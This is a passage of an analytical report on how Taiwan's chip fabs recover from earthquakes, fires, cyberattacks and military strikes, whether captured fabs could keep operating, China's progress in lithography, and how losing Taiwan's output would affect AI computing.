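A magnitude 7.2 earthquake struck Taiwan on 3 April 2024. TSMC (2024) told investors that it had no power outages, and that more than 70% of its machines were working again within ten hours and all of them by the end of the third day. None of its EUV machines was damaged. Business Today's *Equipment in Taiwan fabs have been fully recovered after April 3 earthquake* (2024) adds that some lines in the worst-shaken areas needed more calibration before returning to fully automatic production.

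The recovery was much faster than in 1999, and steady power was probably a major reason. Fabs were also better prepared. Semiconductor Digest reports that few foundries bolted their machines to the floor in 1999, so many machines could slide or topple. According to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan earthquake causes estimated $62 million in damage and disruptions for TSMC*, Taiwan's chipmakers adopted stronger buildings and special machine mountings after the 1999 earthquake. The same article repeats unconfirmed reports of broken beams and columns at a 3 nm fab, which conflict with TSMC's statement that its fabs had no structural damage.

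TSMC expected to recover most of the lost production within the quarter, according to its Q1 2024 earnings call transcript (Insider Monkey, 2024). Chen and Lin reported that its loss after insurance was about NT$3 billion (US$92 million).

A weaker earthquake on 21 January 2025, of magnitude 6.4, cost more. TSMC (2025) put the loss at NT$5.3 billion after insurance, although water and power kept working and the buildings had no structural damage. Taipei Times (2025) attributes the higher cost to the shaking in Tainan, where the science park is a major site for 3 and 5 nm chips. TrendForce's *TSMC Expects Q1 Revenue at Lower End of Guidance due to Earthquake* (2025) says normal production resumed within a few days.

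TSMC did not say how many wafers it scrapped. Tom's Hardware's *Earthquake may have affected 20,000 TSMC wafers* repeats an unconfirmed estimate of up to 20,000. That would be 13 to 20% of the wafers in an average advanced fab, but they probably came from several fabs. TSMC had forecast revenue of US$25 billion to US$25.8 billion for the quarter, and after the earthquake it expected to be nearer the bottom of that range. Dropping from the middle to the bottom would reduce revenue by US$400 million, or about a day and a half of sales.

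The 2016 earthquake in Tainan shows that the share of machines working again can be a poor guide to delays in delivery. On the day of the earthquake, TSMC expected to restore more than 95% of its machines in two to three days. After further checks, it said that more wafers were damaged than it first thought and that some machines would take longer to repair (TSMC, 2016). At the worst-hit fab, deliveries would be 10 to 50 days late, and about 100,000 wafers would arrive a quarter later than planned. Demand elsewhere and a favourable exchange rate more than made up for the effect on TSMC's revenue, so a company's total sales may not reveal serious delays for particular customers.

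Fire does more lasting damage. On 19 March 2021, a copper-plating machine caught fire at a plant in Naka, Japan, where Renesas makes chips for cars and other products. The fire burned 600 square metres, about 5% of the cleanroom, and damaged the water supply and air conditioning, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Renesas semiconductor fab returns to 88 percent capacity after fire*. Production stopped throughout the building for 29 days because soot had spread far beyond the burned area.

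Workers cleaned the floors, walls and ceiling, replaced the air filters and reopened the cleanroom on 9 April. Production restarted on 17 April at just under 10% of capacity. Renesas' *UPDATE 6* (2021) lists targets of 30% within about a week, 50% by the end of April and 100% by the end of May. But some replacement machines did not arrive until late May, and Renesas reached full production only on 24 June, 97 days after the fire. According to Renesas' *UPDATE 10* (2021), the company expected shipments to return to normal around the third week of July, about four months after the fire.

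The Renesas plant lost 29 days of output while it was closed. If output had then risen in a straight line from 10% to 100% over the next 68 days, the plant would have lost the equivalent of another 31 days. The real loss during the restart was probably smaller, since production had reached 88% before all the new machines were running. A reasonable estimate of the total is about 50 to 60 days of lost output, not counting the quarter of the partly finished wafers that Renesas could not save.

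Stock gave customers little protection. Renesas' *UPDATE 4* (2021) put the plant's finished chips at about ¥2 billion, compared with lost sales of ¥13 billion a month, so the stock covered less than five days of sales. Substitution helped more, as Renesas said other factories had the technology to make about two-thirds of the plant's products. A leading-edge fab would have far fewer alternatives.

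Renesas also found replacement machines unusually quickly, and confirmed that it could get 17 of the 23 within April. It could do without four of the others for a time by using newer, higher-capacity machines and production elsewhere. Only ASML makes EUV machines, and they have no such substitute. Damage to a few of them could therefore limit a fab's output for much longer than the Renesas fire did, unless ASML could repair them on site or another customer gave up a machine. The fire at ASML's own Berlin plant was easier to absorb, partly because other ASML sites could help.

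### A destroyed building

No accident in the table destroyed a fab, so the time needed to replace one has to be estimated from how long new fabs take to build. TSMC began building its first Arizona fab in April 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024, about three and a half years later. Its plant in Kumamoto, Japan, which makes older types of chips, took two years and eight months, from April 2022 to December 2024. These times include constructing the building, installing the machines and qualifying the process. Builders in Taiwan have more experience with fabs and might work faster, but they would first have to clear the ruins.

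The wait for new machines could be longer. ASML's planned expansion would let it ship about 85 EUV machines in 2027. If a destroyed fab had 20, replacing them would take almost a quarter of that year's output, and other customers are already trying to book machines years ahead. If other buyers let the damaged company go first, a new fab could be ready in about three years. If it had to wait its turn, the machines might not arrive for three or four years and the first chips would follow more than a year later, so recovery would take four to five years.

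Losing several fabs would be worse than these figures suggest. If Taiwan lost 100 EUV machines, ASML would need more than a year to replace them, even if it sold to nobody else. The same few specialised builders and toolmakers would have to work on every site. A company could also rebuild in another country, and then Taiwan's output might never fully recover even if the world's did.

### Why wartime recovery would be slower

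All these recoveries took place in peacetime, with open ports and much outside help. After the Naka fire, toolmakers, suppliers and construction companies sent up to about 1,600 people a day to help, according to Renesas' *UPDATE 5* (2021). Toolmakers' teams also worked in TSMC's fabs after the 1999 earthquake. UMC said it would have struggled to recover so quickly without its equipment and material suppliers. In 2016, TSMC sent its own staff from Hsinchu and Taichung to Tainan.

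In a war, much of the outside help needed for repairs might not reach Taiwan. Suppose the Naka plant had an average of 800 helpers a day for the 21 days before its cleanroom reopened. A local crew of 200 would need 84 days to do the same work. Some tasks don't go faster with more people, so the real difference could be smaller. But missing parts could delay repairs regardless of crew size. In 1999, UMC needed new quartz tubes for its furnaces and had most of them installed within a week. During a blockade, the lack of one inexpensive part could keep an expensive machine idle for months.

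Some recovery work could go faster in war than in peacetime. A government could put fabs first for repairs, and foreign customers short of chips might give up their own spare parts and places in the queue for new machines. Damage at many fabs at once does not always slow recovery. The Hsinchu park had 28 fabs when the 1999 earthquake struck, and TSMC and UMC both had most of their machines working again within about a week. But the shaking had ended, the roads and ports were usable, and full power returned in days. In a war, repair crews could face new damage before they had repaired the old, and they might not be able to work safely at all.

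After a blockade ended and power returned, new AI processors would take between about five and a half and eight and a half months to reach customers. This assumes that requalification would take between six weeks, as at Samsung's Austin fab, and Gelsinger's figure of 90 days. The first wafers started afterwards would then need 14 to 20 weeks in the fab and roughly a month of testing and packaging. Wafers that had survived the shutdown could be ready sooner, so whether managers had time to store them properly would matter a great deal.

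## What do known attacks on chip plants and their suppliers show?

No company or government has publicly confirmed a deliberate attack that stopped a leading-edge fab (one that makes logic chips at 7 nm or newer). The closest cases differ in target or cause. Ukraine has repeatedly struck a Russian plant that makes military chips, and one of the strikes may have stopped it for months. In 2018, malware introduced by accident disrupted some of TSMC's machines for up to three days. In 2023, a ransomware attack on MKS Instruments, an American supplier to toolmakers, delayed about a fifth of the sales the company expected that quarter.

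### What counts as sabotage

Sabotage is deliberate damage or disruption to production by someone who tries to hide their role. An accident can do the same harm, but nobody intends it. Theft is deliberate and usually secret, but copying a chip design doesn't stop the fab from working. In an open military attack, a state uses armed force and admits it or makes little effort to hide it.

Ransomware, which criminals use to lock a company out of its own computers and demand payment, is harder to classify. It meets the definition of sabotage because the criminals disrupt work on purpose and conceal who they are, but they want money and would usually be happy for production to resume once paid.

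### Why sabotage is hard to prove in a fab

After a suspicious stoppage, investigators have to work out whether someone caused it on purpose and, if so, who. A missile strike is clearly deliberate, and there is usually little doubt about who launched it. Sabotage inside a fab can be hard to recognize and to trace to a culprit, because machines break down and yields fall all the time for ordinary reasons.

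The size of a loss doesn't help much in telling sabotage from an accident. The faulty photoresist that ruined wafers at TSMC in January 2019 was an accident, and TSMC put the cost at NT$3.4 billion, about 30% more than that of the malware outbreak five months earlier. Delays also make the cause harder to find, because a fault that shows up in final testing may have begun months before, and technicians may since have cleaned or repaired the machine responsible.

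The rarity of sabotage makes false alarms a serious problem. Suppose, for illustration, that a group of fabs has 1,000 serious faults a year and that sabotage causes one of them. Investigators recognise sabotage 90% of the time and wrongly suspect it in 2% of ordinary faults. In an average year they would raise about 20 false alarms and 0.9 true ones, so the chance that a suspected case was real would be:

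0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 20) ≈ 4%

If sabotage caused 50 of the 1,000 faults, the same investigators would be right about 70% of the time when they blamed sabotage. The reliability of their finding therefore depends on how common sabotage was, which nobody knows. This makes the finding a weak basis for accusing another country, and it is a problem for any theory in which AI powers deter one another through sabotage.

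### The strikes on Kremniy El

Kremniy El, in the city of Bryansk, is one of Russia's largest microelectronics makers. It has 1,700 employees and produces 3.9 billion roubles' worth of goods a year (about $40 million), according to The Moscow Times' *Major Russian Microchip Factory Halts Production After Ukrainian Drone Strikes* (2025). TSMC took in about $40 million every three and a half hours in early 2025. Russia's defence ministry buys 94% of the plant's output, which includes parts for cruise missiles and air defence systems.

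Ukrainian drones hit the plant in August and September 2023, according to The Insider's *Major Russian chip manufacturer suspends production following Ukrainian drone attack*, and RBC-Ukraine lists another attack in June 2024. A strike on 19 October 2024 stopped production, and the plant's press service announced the halt, according to Artemchuk's *One of Russia's largest microelectronics manufacturers halts operations temporarily* (2024). Militarnyi's *Microelectronics plant halts production after UAV attack* (2024) reports that satellite images taken two days later show damage to production buildings, and that sanctions were making it hard to buy spare parts for the repairs.

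On 24 January 2025 the plant announced another halt, after six drones damaged production facilities and a store of finished products. At least part of the plant was therefore working again by then, so the October stoppage lasted at most 97 days and may have been much shorter. The plant's own statements are fairly good evidence that both halts happened, since a Russian arms supplier has little reason to exaggerate Ukraine's success. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Drones strike Bryansk Kremniy EL plant again*, drones struck again in late April, the third strike in just over six months.

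In the heaviest known attack, on 10 March 2026, Ukraine fired British-made cruise missiles at the plant. President Zelensky announced the strike that night (Reuters, 2026). The regional governor reported six dead and 42 injured (Novaya Gazeta Europe, 2026), and Meduza (2026) later reported at least seven civilian deaths.

Ukraine's General Staff said fire spread across about 1,000 square metres of the Bryansk plant's main production building, destroyed its roof, and burned another 400 square metres in a warehouse. It expected production to stop for about six months, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Strike on Bryansk plant could halt Iskander chip supply for six months*.

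Independent evidence supports only part of this claim. A week after the strike, the Warsaw think tank OSW (2026) wrote that nobody had yet published satellite images confirming the damage. But Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Missile Strike Destroys Main Production Facility at Kremniy El Plant* (2026) describes images, analysed by a Ukrainian open-source group, that show extensive damage to the roof and probably to the floors inside. OSW may have written before these images appeared, or may not have known of them. Images of the roof can't show how many machines still work.

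Six months is a plausible estimate. The Renesas factory in Naka took 97 days to recover from a smaller fire, and it had much better access to foreign equipment than Kremniy El. In April a pro-Ukrainian partisan group said production was still halted, according to Ukrinform's *Russian plant 'Kremniy El' still not resumed production after strike*, but no outside observer has confirmed this.

The news site Holovne v Ukraini (2026) reported that Ukraine struck the plant again on 7 July, 119 days after the March attack, and that Ukraine's General Staff said it was still assessing the damage. Ukraine may have thought the plant was producing again or may have wanted to interrupt the repairs, so we can't tell from the date of the second strike whether the six-month estimate was right.

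The effect on Russia's missile production is even less certain. The General Staff called the plant one of several sources of such chips, so weapons makers may have had other suppliers or their own stocks.

### The malware outbreak at TSMC

On the evening of 3 August 2018, malware disrupted some of TSMC's computer systems and production machines in Taiwan. TSMC (2018) reported that about 80% of the affected machines were working again by the afternoon of 5 August, and the rest had recovered by 6 August, according to its 2018 annual report. TSMC did not publish the number of machines affected, but said that some fabs were hit harder than others. It blamed a mistake by its own staff and found that the malware had not compromised any data. There is no evidence that anyone aimed the malware at TSMC.

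Published figures for the outbreak's cost to TSMC range from 1% to 3% of a quarter's revenue. TSMC first expected the outbreak to reduce third-quarter revenue by 3%, then lowered that estimate to 2%, or about US$170 million, according to the Liberty Times. In its annual report, it gave the final loss as NT$2.6 billion (US$85 million), about 1% of the revenue it had forecast for the quarter. The final figure is lower partly because it measures extra costs that TSMC could not recover by delivering late, while the 2% measured sales, most of which TSMC expected to make in the following quarter.

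A 2% fall in quarterly revenue is less than two days of sales. If the outbreak had stopped every fab for three days and ruined a tenth of the wafers in process, TSMC would have lost more than a week of output. So either most machines kept running or very few wafers were spoiled, and probably both. TSMC could also make up some of the lost output in the fourth quarter.

### The ransomware attack on MKS Instruments

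MKS makes instruments and subsystems that toolmakers build into chip machines, and its customers include Applied Materials, ASML and several chipmakers. It discovered a ransomware attack on 3 February 2023. Later that month MKS Instruments (2023) told investors that two of its three divisions were having serious trouble processing orders, shipping products and servicing customers' equipment, while the third was unaffected.

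Before the ransomware attack, MKS had expected revenue of about $1 billion for the quarter. Afterwards it forecast that it would lose at least $200 million of that, according to Manufacturing Dive. Actual revenue was $794 million, down from $1,085 million in the previous quarter. MKS had expected about $85 million of that fall before the attack, so the ransomware probably caused about 70% of it. The direct cost of dealing with the attack, mainly for outside experts and restoring systems, was only $7 million after recoveries, MKS reported on 3 May. By then it had restored its operations worldwide. Revenue rose to $1.0 billion in the second quarter, which suggests that many customers had waited for their orders rather than cancelling them.

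The disruption reached Applied Materials within two weeks. On 16 February, Applied Materials (2023) forecast sales of $6.4 billion for the quarter to the end of April, after subtracting $250 million for a cyber incident at a supplier. It did not name the supplier, but Bloomberg's *Applied Materials’ Sales Shortfall Linked to Cyberattack at MKS* linked the warning to MKS, and several analysts told The Record the same. Applied expected to lose more than MKS did, probably because a missing part can delay the sale of a machine worth many times as much.

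The $250 million was a forecast, and the real cost was probably much lower. Applied's sales for the quarter were $6.63 billion, only $20 million less than it would have forecast without the incident. In May it told investors that it had mitigated most of the supplier's problem. Strong demand could also have raised sales, so the sales figures don't show the exact cost.

If Applied's shipments had stayed low for longer, fabs would have received new machines late but could have kept using the ones they had. MKS's trouble servicing equipment might have affected existing production sooner. There is no public sign that any fab lost output.

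The attackers' identity is not public. The CyberWire reported later in February that no criminal group had claimed the attack. A victim may prefer not to name its attackers, particularly if it has negotiated with them.

### How the cases compare

| Case | Kind of event | Length of disruption | Effect on customers | Who was responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, August 2018 | Accident involving malware | Up to 3 days | Some deliveries a quarter late | TSMC's own staff, by mistake |
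| MKS, February 2023 | Sabotage for ransom | Up to 3 months | Applied forecast $250 million less in sales but avoided most of the loss | Unknown |
| Kremniy El, October 2024 | Open military attack | Up to 97 days | No figures published | Ukraine |
| Kremniy El, March 2026 | Open military attack | About 6 months, by Ukraine's estimate | No independent figures | Ukraine |

MKS took much longer to recover from its attack than TSMC did from its outbreak, although neither incident is known to have destroyed any machines, so physical damage is not the only thing that slows recovery. The durations in the table are not strictly comparable, because MKS could ship some goods throughout, while the strikes on Kremniy El stopped production.

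The MKS attack is the only case that meets the definition of sabotage and the only one whose culprit remains unknown. One case can't establish a pattern, but this one fits the expectation that hidden attacks are harder to attribute than missile strikes.

### Why is there no known attack on a leading-edge fab?

Restraint probably explains why there has been no large, open attack. Most leading-edge fabs are in Taiwan and South Korea, and there has been no fighting in either place since the fabs opened. Bombing one would start a war or greatly widen an existing one. Countries already at war have shown less restraint towards industrial plants. Ukraine struck Kremniy El because it supplied Russian weapons, and Iran hit the gas complex at Ras Laffan. These attacks suggest that fabs have been spared more because they are in countries at peace than because attackers treat chipmaking as off limits.

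Secrecy could explain why no smaller attacks are known. A company that lost weeks of output would have to tell its investors, and its customers would notice late deliveries. But a loss the size of the one from the 2018 outbreak would be only about 0.3% of TSMC's quarterly revenue at early 2025 levels, so the company might not report it separately. It might also mistake an attack for an ordinary fault if its engineers never found the cause. Governments may know of attempts but keep them secret to protect their intelligence sources.

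The evidence that leading-edge fabs are hard to attack is the weakest. TSMC recovered quickly from a malware infection in 2018 and says it has strengthened its defences since, but the malware was stray, so we can infer little from the incident about what a capable state could do on purpose. We also don't know how many people have tried to attack a leading-edge fab and failed.

A record with no serious attacks is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the chance of a serious attack were 14% a year, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 20 years. Those years were almost all peaceful where the fabs are, so the record is weak evidence of the risk during a war or a severe crisis over Taiwan.

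## Could a fab run without its own staff, or under an occupier?

A fab making chips at 7 nm or newer could probably run for a few weeks without its most experienced engineers before its yield fell badly. If an occupier captured Taiwan's fabs intact and kept many of their staff, it could probably make some advanced chips at a low yield for months, perhaps years, but it would be very unlikely to keep up with new processes elsewhere. Nobody has tested this, and the nearest evidence comes from TSMC's start in Arizona and from Chinese efforts to make advanced chips without the newest foreign machines.

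### What experienced staff know

Each step in a fab has a recipe, a written list of settings such as temperature, pressure and time. Recipes are enough for normal operation, but they help much less when every machine follows its recipe and the chips still fail.

Engineers then start from a map of the failed chips on the wafer. A ring of failures near the edge may mean an uneven film, a curved scratch may come from a polishing machine, and a defect at the same spot in every exposure usually points to the photomask. But different faults can leave the same pattern, and the wafer may have passed through the faulty machine two months earlier. Someone who has seen the pattern before may find the cause in hours, while a newcomer may have to check one step after another as the machine spoils more wafers.

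The steps also depend on one another. If a film comes out slightly too thick, the next machine has to etch for longer, which may make the lines narrower and change how the transistors behave. Engineers therefore have to adjust several steps together, and very small losses add up. Suppose a process has 1,000 steps and each ruins one chip in 10,000. The yield is then:

0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 90%

If each step ruins one chip in 2,000 instead, the yield drops to 61% and the fab makes a third fewer working chips.

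Staff also have to decide which damaged wafers are worth finishing. Suppose a mistake has cut a wafer's expected yield from 80% to 40%, and the fab is full, so finishing that wafer takes machine time from a new one. The wafer is well worth finishing if only a tenth of its steps are left, because it will give half the usual number of chips for a tenth of the work, but it's better to scrap it and start another if nine-tenths are left. Staff need experience to estimate how far the mistake has cut the yield.

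Much of this knowledge moves only with the people who have it. Liang Mong Song worked at TSMC and Samsung before he joined SMIC, and AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* attributes SMIC's rise to a global company to him and the engineers he brought along. The same is true of toolmaking. Chinese engineers completed a prototype EUV machine in early 2025, and people who know the project told Reuters that copying ASML's technology would have been nearly impossible without former ASML staff (*Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power*, 2025).

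### TSMC's start in Arizona

TSMC's first fab in Arizona is the best public test of moving this knowledge to a new place. In July 2023 TSMC postponed the planned start of production there from 2024 to 2025, saying it couldn't find enough skilled workers to install the machines and would send experienced technicians from Taiwan. A local union objected to visas for about 500 of them. In August 2024 the New York Times reported that about half of the site's 2,200 employees had come from Taiwan. TSMC had also sent many of its American recruits to Taiwan for a year or more of training.

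The fab began volume production in the fourth quarter of 2024, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Arizona project proceeds well but faces water, labor challenges* (2026), so the delay was shorter than TSMC had feared. That October, Rick Cassidy, president of TSMC's American division, reportedly told a webinar that yield in early trials was about four percentage points higher than at similar plants in Taiwan. In 2026 TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, said more cautiously that yield was no worse than at the main Taiwanese fab, according to Mail.ru's *TSMC вложит еще $100 млрд в заводы в США*.

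Neither man gave a yield figure, and both had reason to praise the plant, but other evidence supports them. The Arizona site made a profit of NT$16.14 billion (US$514 million) in 2025, and AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026) suggests that its output for Apple alone is now high.

The Arizona fab achieved a good yield with half its staff from Taiwan, so the result doesn't show that a fab can run without them. It also received a 4 nm process that Taiwanese fabs had been running for about two years, so engineers in Taiwan had already solved most of its problems. By contrast, a captured fab would still have its machines but would have lost many of its staff.

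Arizona shows that newcomers can learn to run an advanced line with experienced colleagues beside them, and roughly how long this takes. The first machines arrived in December 2022, about two years before volume production. At the second fab, this interval may fall to about a year. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, expects its machines to start arriving in the fourth quarter of 2026, and Hartware's *TSMCs 3-nm-Produktion in Arizona startet früher als geplant* (2026) forecasts volume production in the second half of 2027. But Focus Taiwan reports that TSMC still wants to bring in staff from abroad and has had trouble getting visas for them.

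### How war could remove staff

Engineers with job offers or family abroad could leave Taiwan before the fighting began, if flights were still running. Senior engineers would probably find this easiest. Taiwan conscripts young men and keeps them on reserve lists afterwards, so mobilisation would take mainly younger technicians unless the government exempted them. Fighting could also injure staff or keep them at home.

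Under occupation, some staff might refuse to work. The occupier could force engineers to come to the fab, but it would struggle to make them find faults, because it couldn't easily tell whether an engineer was unable to find a fault or unwilling to.

A fab needs skilled people in every area, so overall attendance can be misleading. Suppose a fab has 40 specialised areas, each with five people who can solve its hardest faults. If half of these people are missing at random, about one area has nobody left. If 80% are missing, about 13 areas have nobody. Almost every wafer passes through most of the areas, so one serious fault in any of them could stop the line. The gaps would be worse if people from the same area left together, and smaller if staff were cross-trained or could get advice by phone from engineers abroad.

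TSMC has no publicly known plan for evacuating its engineers or keeping them out of the army. It may well have a private one, since it has moved staff between its sites after earthquakes. Its Arizona workers would survive a war in Taiwan, but sending them back to help would be difficult and dangerous.

### Can ASML switch off EUV machines remotely?

In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML and TSMC had ways to disable EUV machines if China invaded Taiwan. Taipei Times also published the article. It describes a remote shut-off that ASML could use as part of its normal servicing and updates, but gives no details of anything TSMC could do alone. Most of its important claims come from people whom Bloomberg did not name:

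| Claim | Who made it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| ASML can shut off EUV machines remotely | Unnamed people | ASML and TSMC declined to comment |
| ASML assured Dutch officials that it could do this | Two unnamed people | ASML and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment |
| The Netherlands has simulated an invasion of Taiwan | Unnamed people | The ministry declined to comment |
| EUV machines quickly stop working without ASML's parts | Unnamed people | None reported |
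| An invasion would leave TSMC's fabs "non-operable" | Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman | Said publicly, on CNN |

Neither company confirmed the shut-off. Bloomberg presented Liu's remark as a hint that an invader would find the machines out of order. But Liu said in the same interview that fabs depend on constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States. Losing that contact would make a fab unusable to an invader even if nobody switched off the machines.

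Later accounts have made the evidence sound stronger. McKinney (2024), in *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence*, writes that the Dutch government has practised using the switch, but Bloomberg reported only that the government had simulated an invasion. He also notes that, soon after Bloomberg's article appeared, Taiwan's technology minister implied that a command could reach the machines over the internet. The minister's hint supports Bloomberg's report but is weaker evidence than a statement from ASML.

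Even a real shut-off might not work in a war. McKinney doubts that the command would reach the machines if Taiwan had lost its internet connections. It is also unclear from Bloomberg's account whether the shut-off damages a machine or only locks its software. A lock would leave the mirrors, lasers and pumps in working order. An occupier's engineers could then try to replace the software, but this would take a long time because an EUV machine runs on millions of lines of code.

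### Sacks and McKinney on captured fabs

David Sacks, a researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the United States could make captured fabs useless without physically damaging them. (He is not the investor of the same name who advised President Trump on AI.) In *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* (May 2023), he argues that Washington could bar American companies from supporting fabs under Chinese control. He considers machines from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA irreplaceable, so the captured firms "would be unable to maintain existing equipment, much less keep pace" with competitors.

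Jared McKinney, who teaches at the US Air War College, replies that Chinese engineers would eventually find a good enough solution, as they already had with DUV lithography. He co-wrote the "broken nest" proposal that Taiwan threaten to disable its own fabs, and he thinks relying on foreign suppliers is too uncertain to deter China.

Neither Sacks nor McKinney gives a date, so Sacks could be right about the first few years and McKinney about the following ten.

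McKinney's DUV example supports only part of his case. SMIC's success at 7 nm shows that Chinese engineers can develop a process on ASML's machines, but it is weak evidence that they can make parts for a foreign machine without its maker's help. Even SMIC's newest process relies on equipment bought before 2022, with some Chinese tools, according to Tom's Hardware.

The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, could provide a better test. It would stop ASML from servicing the immersion DUV machines that SMIC and four other Chinese companies already own, according to bin.ua's *Конкурент ASML*. A House committee approved it in April 2026. If the bill became law and ASML complied, the output of those machines over the next year or two would show how well Chinese fabs could maintain them alone.

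Sacks's claim that American machines are irreplaceable looks weaker than it did in 2023. YMTC, the Chinese flash memory maker, got about half of its equipment from American suppliers before the 2022 export controls. It is now moving towards fabs that use mainly Chinese tools, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). But the shift has taken about four years, and YMTC can plan new fabs around Chinese machines. An occupier would take over thousands of process steps that TSMC had tuned to American, Japanese and Dutch machines, and would have to requalify each step whose machine it replaced.

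### How far China has got with chips and lithography

SMIC's newest process, N+3, is the best evidence of what Chinese engineers can do with older machines. Ahmad and Wagner took apart a Huawei phone processor, the Kirin 9030, and found that SMIC had packed its circuits about as densely as TSMC does at 6 nm, without using EUV (*Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, 2026). TSMC's 6 nm process refines the 7 nm process it launched in 2018. SMIC's process costs more than TSMC's, and its engineers have less control over variation.

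TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* places N+3 well behind the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. The gap also shows in power use. Ahmad and Wagner report that one of Apple's low-power processor cores outperforms Huawei's fastest core by 20% while using 1 watt instead of 4.5, though they attribute part of this gap to Huawei's design.

Large AI chips are harder still. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) predicts that N+3 yields will be too low for them. A simple model, which assumes that defects land on the wafer at random, shows why size matters so much:

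yield = e^(−defects per cm² × chip area in cm²)

The Kirin 9030 phone chip covers about 1.4 square centimetres, while a large AI chip covers about 8. If the phone chip has a yield of 80%, the same process gives about 28% for the AI chip, and if the phone chip's yield is 60%, the AI chip's is only about 5%. Designers can reduce the loss by switching off faulty parts of a chip and using the rest. Low yield makes large AI chips expensive but does not rule them out, and Huawei already sells AI processors made on SMIC's older 7 nm process.

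China is further behind in lithography machines. A state-owned company in Shanghai began making immersion DUV machines in 2026, with about five planned for that year and 20 for 2027. bin.ua adds that some critical parts still come from Japan and that fabs may need many months to qualify the machines. ASML expects to ship about 130 immersion machines in 2026.

Forecasts of further progress differ partly because they concern different milestones:

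| Milestone in China | Expected date | Source |
|---|---|---|
| High-volume production of immersion DUV machines | 2028 to 2031 | UBS, in TrendForce |
| Large-scale 7 nm production on Chinese DUV machines | Mid-2030s | AI Futures Project |
| Working chips from the EUV prototype | 2028 (official goal) or 2030 (people close to the project) | Reuters |
| Large-scale chip production on Chinese EUV machines | Late 2030s | AI Futures Project |

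The AI Futures Project bases its dates on ASML's history. The chip industry took 23 years to get from the first commercial EUV programme, in 1997, to 5 nm production in 2020. The same interval would put China at 5 nm production in 2038 if its effort began in 2015, or in 2044 if it began in earnest in 2021. Matching China's 2025 prototype to the machines ASML had between 2006 and 2008 gives 2037 to 2039. One company's history is weak evidence for a forecast. China can skip ASML's dead ends, copy its designs and use AI to help with the engineering, but its suppliers are weaker than ASML's were.

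News from October 2026 doesn't change these dates much. Huawei's Richard Yu confirmed that China was developing EUV machines but gave no date, according to *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026). A Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, presented a prototype light source and promised to commercialise it within three to five years. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, reports that its performance is far below what a fab needs. The light source is also only one part of an EUV machine. An engineer points out in The Korea Herald's *Why China’s EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade* that Nikon and Canon, which once dominated lithography, never made EUV work commercially.

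### Would capturing the machines change these forecasts?

Repairing a captured EUV machine would be easier than building one from nothing. China's engineers built their prototype without having bought a complete EUV machine, partly by salvaging components from older ASML equipment. Reuters reports that a team of about 100 recent graduates takes lithography parts apart and reassembles them. Captured fabs would give such teams dozens of complete machines to study. They might also supply technicians who know the machines well, since TSMC's own staff do some of the routine maintenance. All of this supports McKinney's argument, and none of it is included in the forecasts above.

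Two shortages support Sacks's view. The collector mirrors in EUV machines wear out, and China may struggle to replace them because optics are the weakest part of its prototype. Photoresist could run out even sooner. According to the AI Futures Project, Chinese companies make less than 1% of the photoresist that China uses even for most DUV lithography, and have barely begun research on the EUV kind. If Japan stopped selling it, a captured fab could use up its EUV photoresist within months, while most of its machines still worked. Stockpiling can't prevent this for long because photoresist spoils.

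### Running for weeks, running for years and keeping pace

A captured fab could run for a few weeks if it kept its power and most of its staff, because it would already have materials, spares and working settings. But the invasion would very probably have stopped production first. Restarting the fab could be harder than keeping it running for those few weeks, because the occupier would need to requalify all of it, which is when engineers most need help from toolmakers.

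An occupier could keep some machines working for years by taking parts from others. Suppose it captured 100 working EUV machines and used 20. At the failure rate in the earlier spare-parts example, those 20 would need ten replacement modules a year, and the 80 idle machines could supply them for eight years. If modules failed four times as often, the supply would last two years.

With a fifth of the machines and half the usual yield, the fabs would make about a tenth as many chips as before. A company would go bankrupt on that output, but a government might accept the cost to get chips it couldn't make at home. The government would still need a supply of photoresist, and the machines would have to survive the war and any attempt to disable them.

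Keeping pace with the rest of the industry would be much harder. TSMC develops each new process together with its toolmakers, and its manager responsible for EUV has described TSMC and ASML as "one team". An occupier would lose that partnership immediately. It would start with TSMC's 2 nm process, which is several generations ahead of SMIC's, but would fall further behind each time Intel or Samsung introduced a newer process. TSMC would also slow down, because it starts its newest processes in Taiwan and transfers them abroad later. The gap between the captured fabs and the rest of the industry might therefore grow more slowly than Sacks expects, at least until TSMC had rebuilt its research elsewhere.

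## What would losing Taiwan's output do to AI computing and the world economy?

If Taiwan stopped supplying chips, the AI processors already in data centres would keep working, but very few new ones would be made. After a year, the world would have roughly half the AI computing power it would otherwise have had, though still more than at the start. Published estimates of the wider economic loss run from about $2 trillion for a blockade to $10.6 trillion for a war between the United States and China. The United States would lose a larger share of its new AI processors than China would, but China's economy would probably shrink more.

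### Installed processors and new ones

Most of the world's AI processors are far from Taiwan. *AI chips*, a set of data and reports from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that 72% of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 went to the United States. Fighting around Taiwan would leave those machines running but cut off the supply of new ones, which matters because the installed stock has been growing fast.

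Suppose the stock would normally triple in a year, growing by the same percentage each month. Taiwan's output stops, but deliveries continue for four months because some chips are already in packaging, in transit or waiting for installation. After twelve months, the stock as a share of what it would have been is:

3^(4/12) ÷ 3 ≈ 1.44 ÷ 3 ≈ 48%

The world would have 44% more computing power than when the crisis began, but less than half of what it would have had if the crisis had not happened.

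The assumption that computing capacity triples in a year is slightly too high for 2026. In November, Epoch AI estimated that capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. It also finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. With 2.6-fold growth, the same calculation gives 53%.

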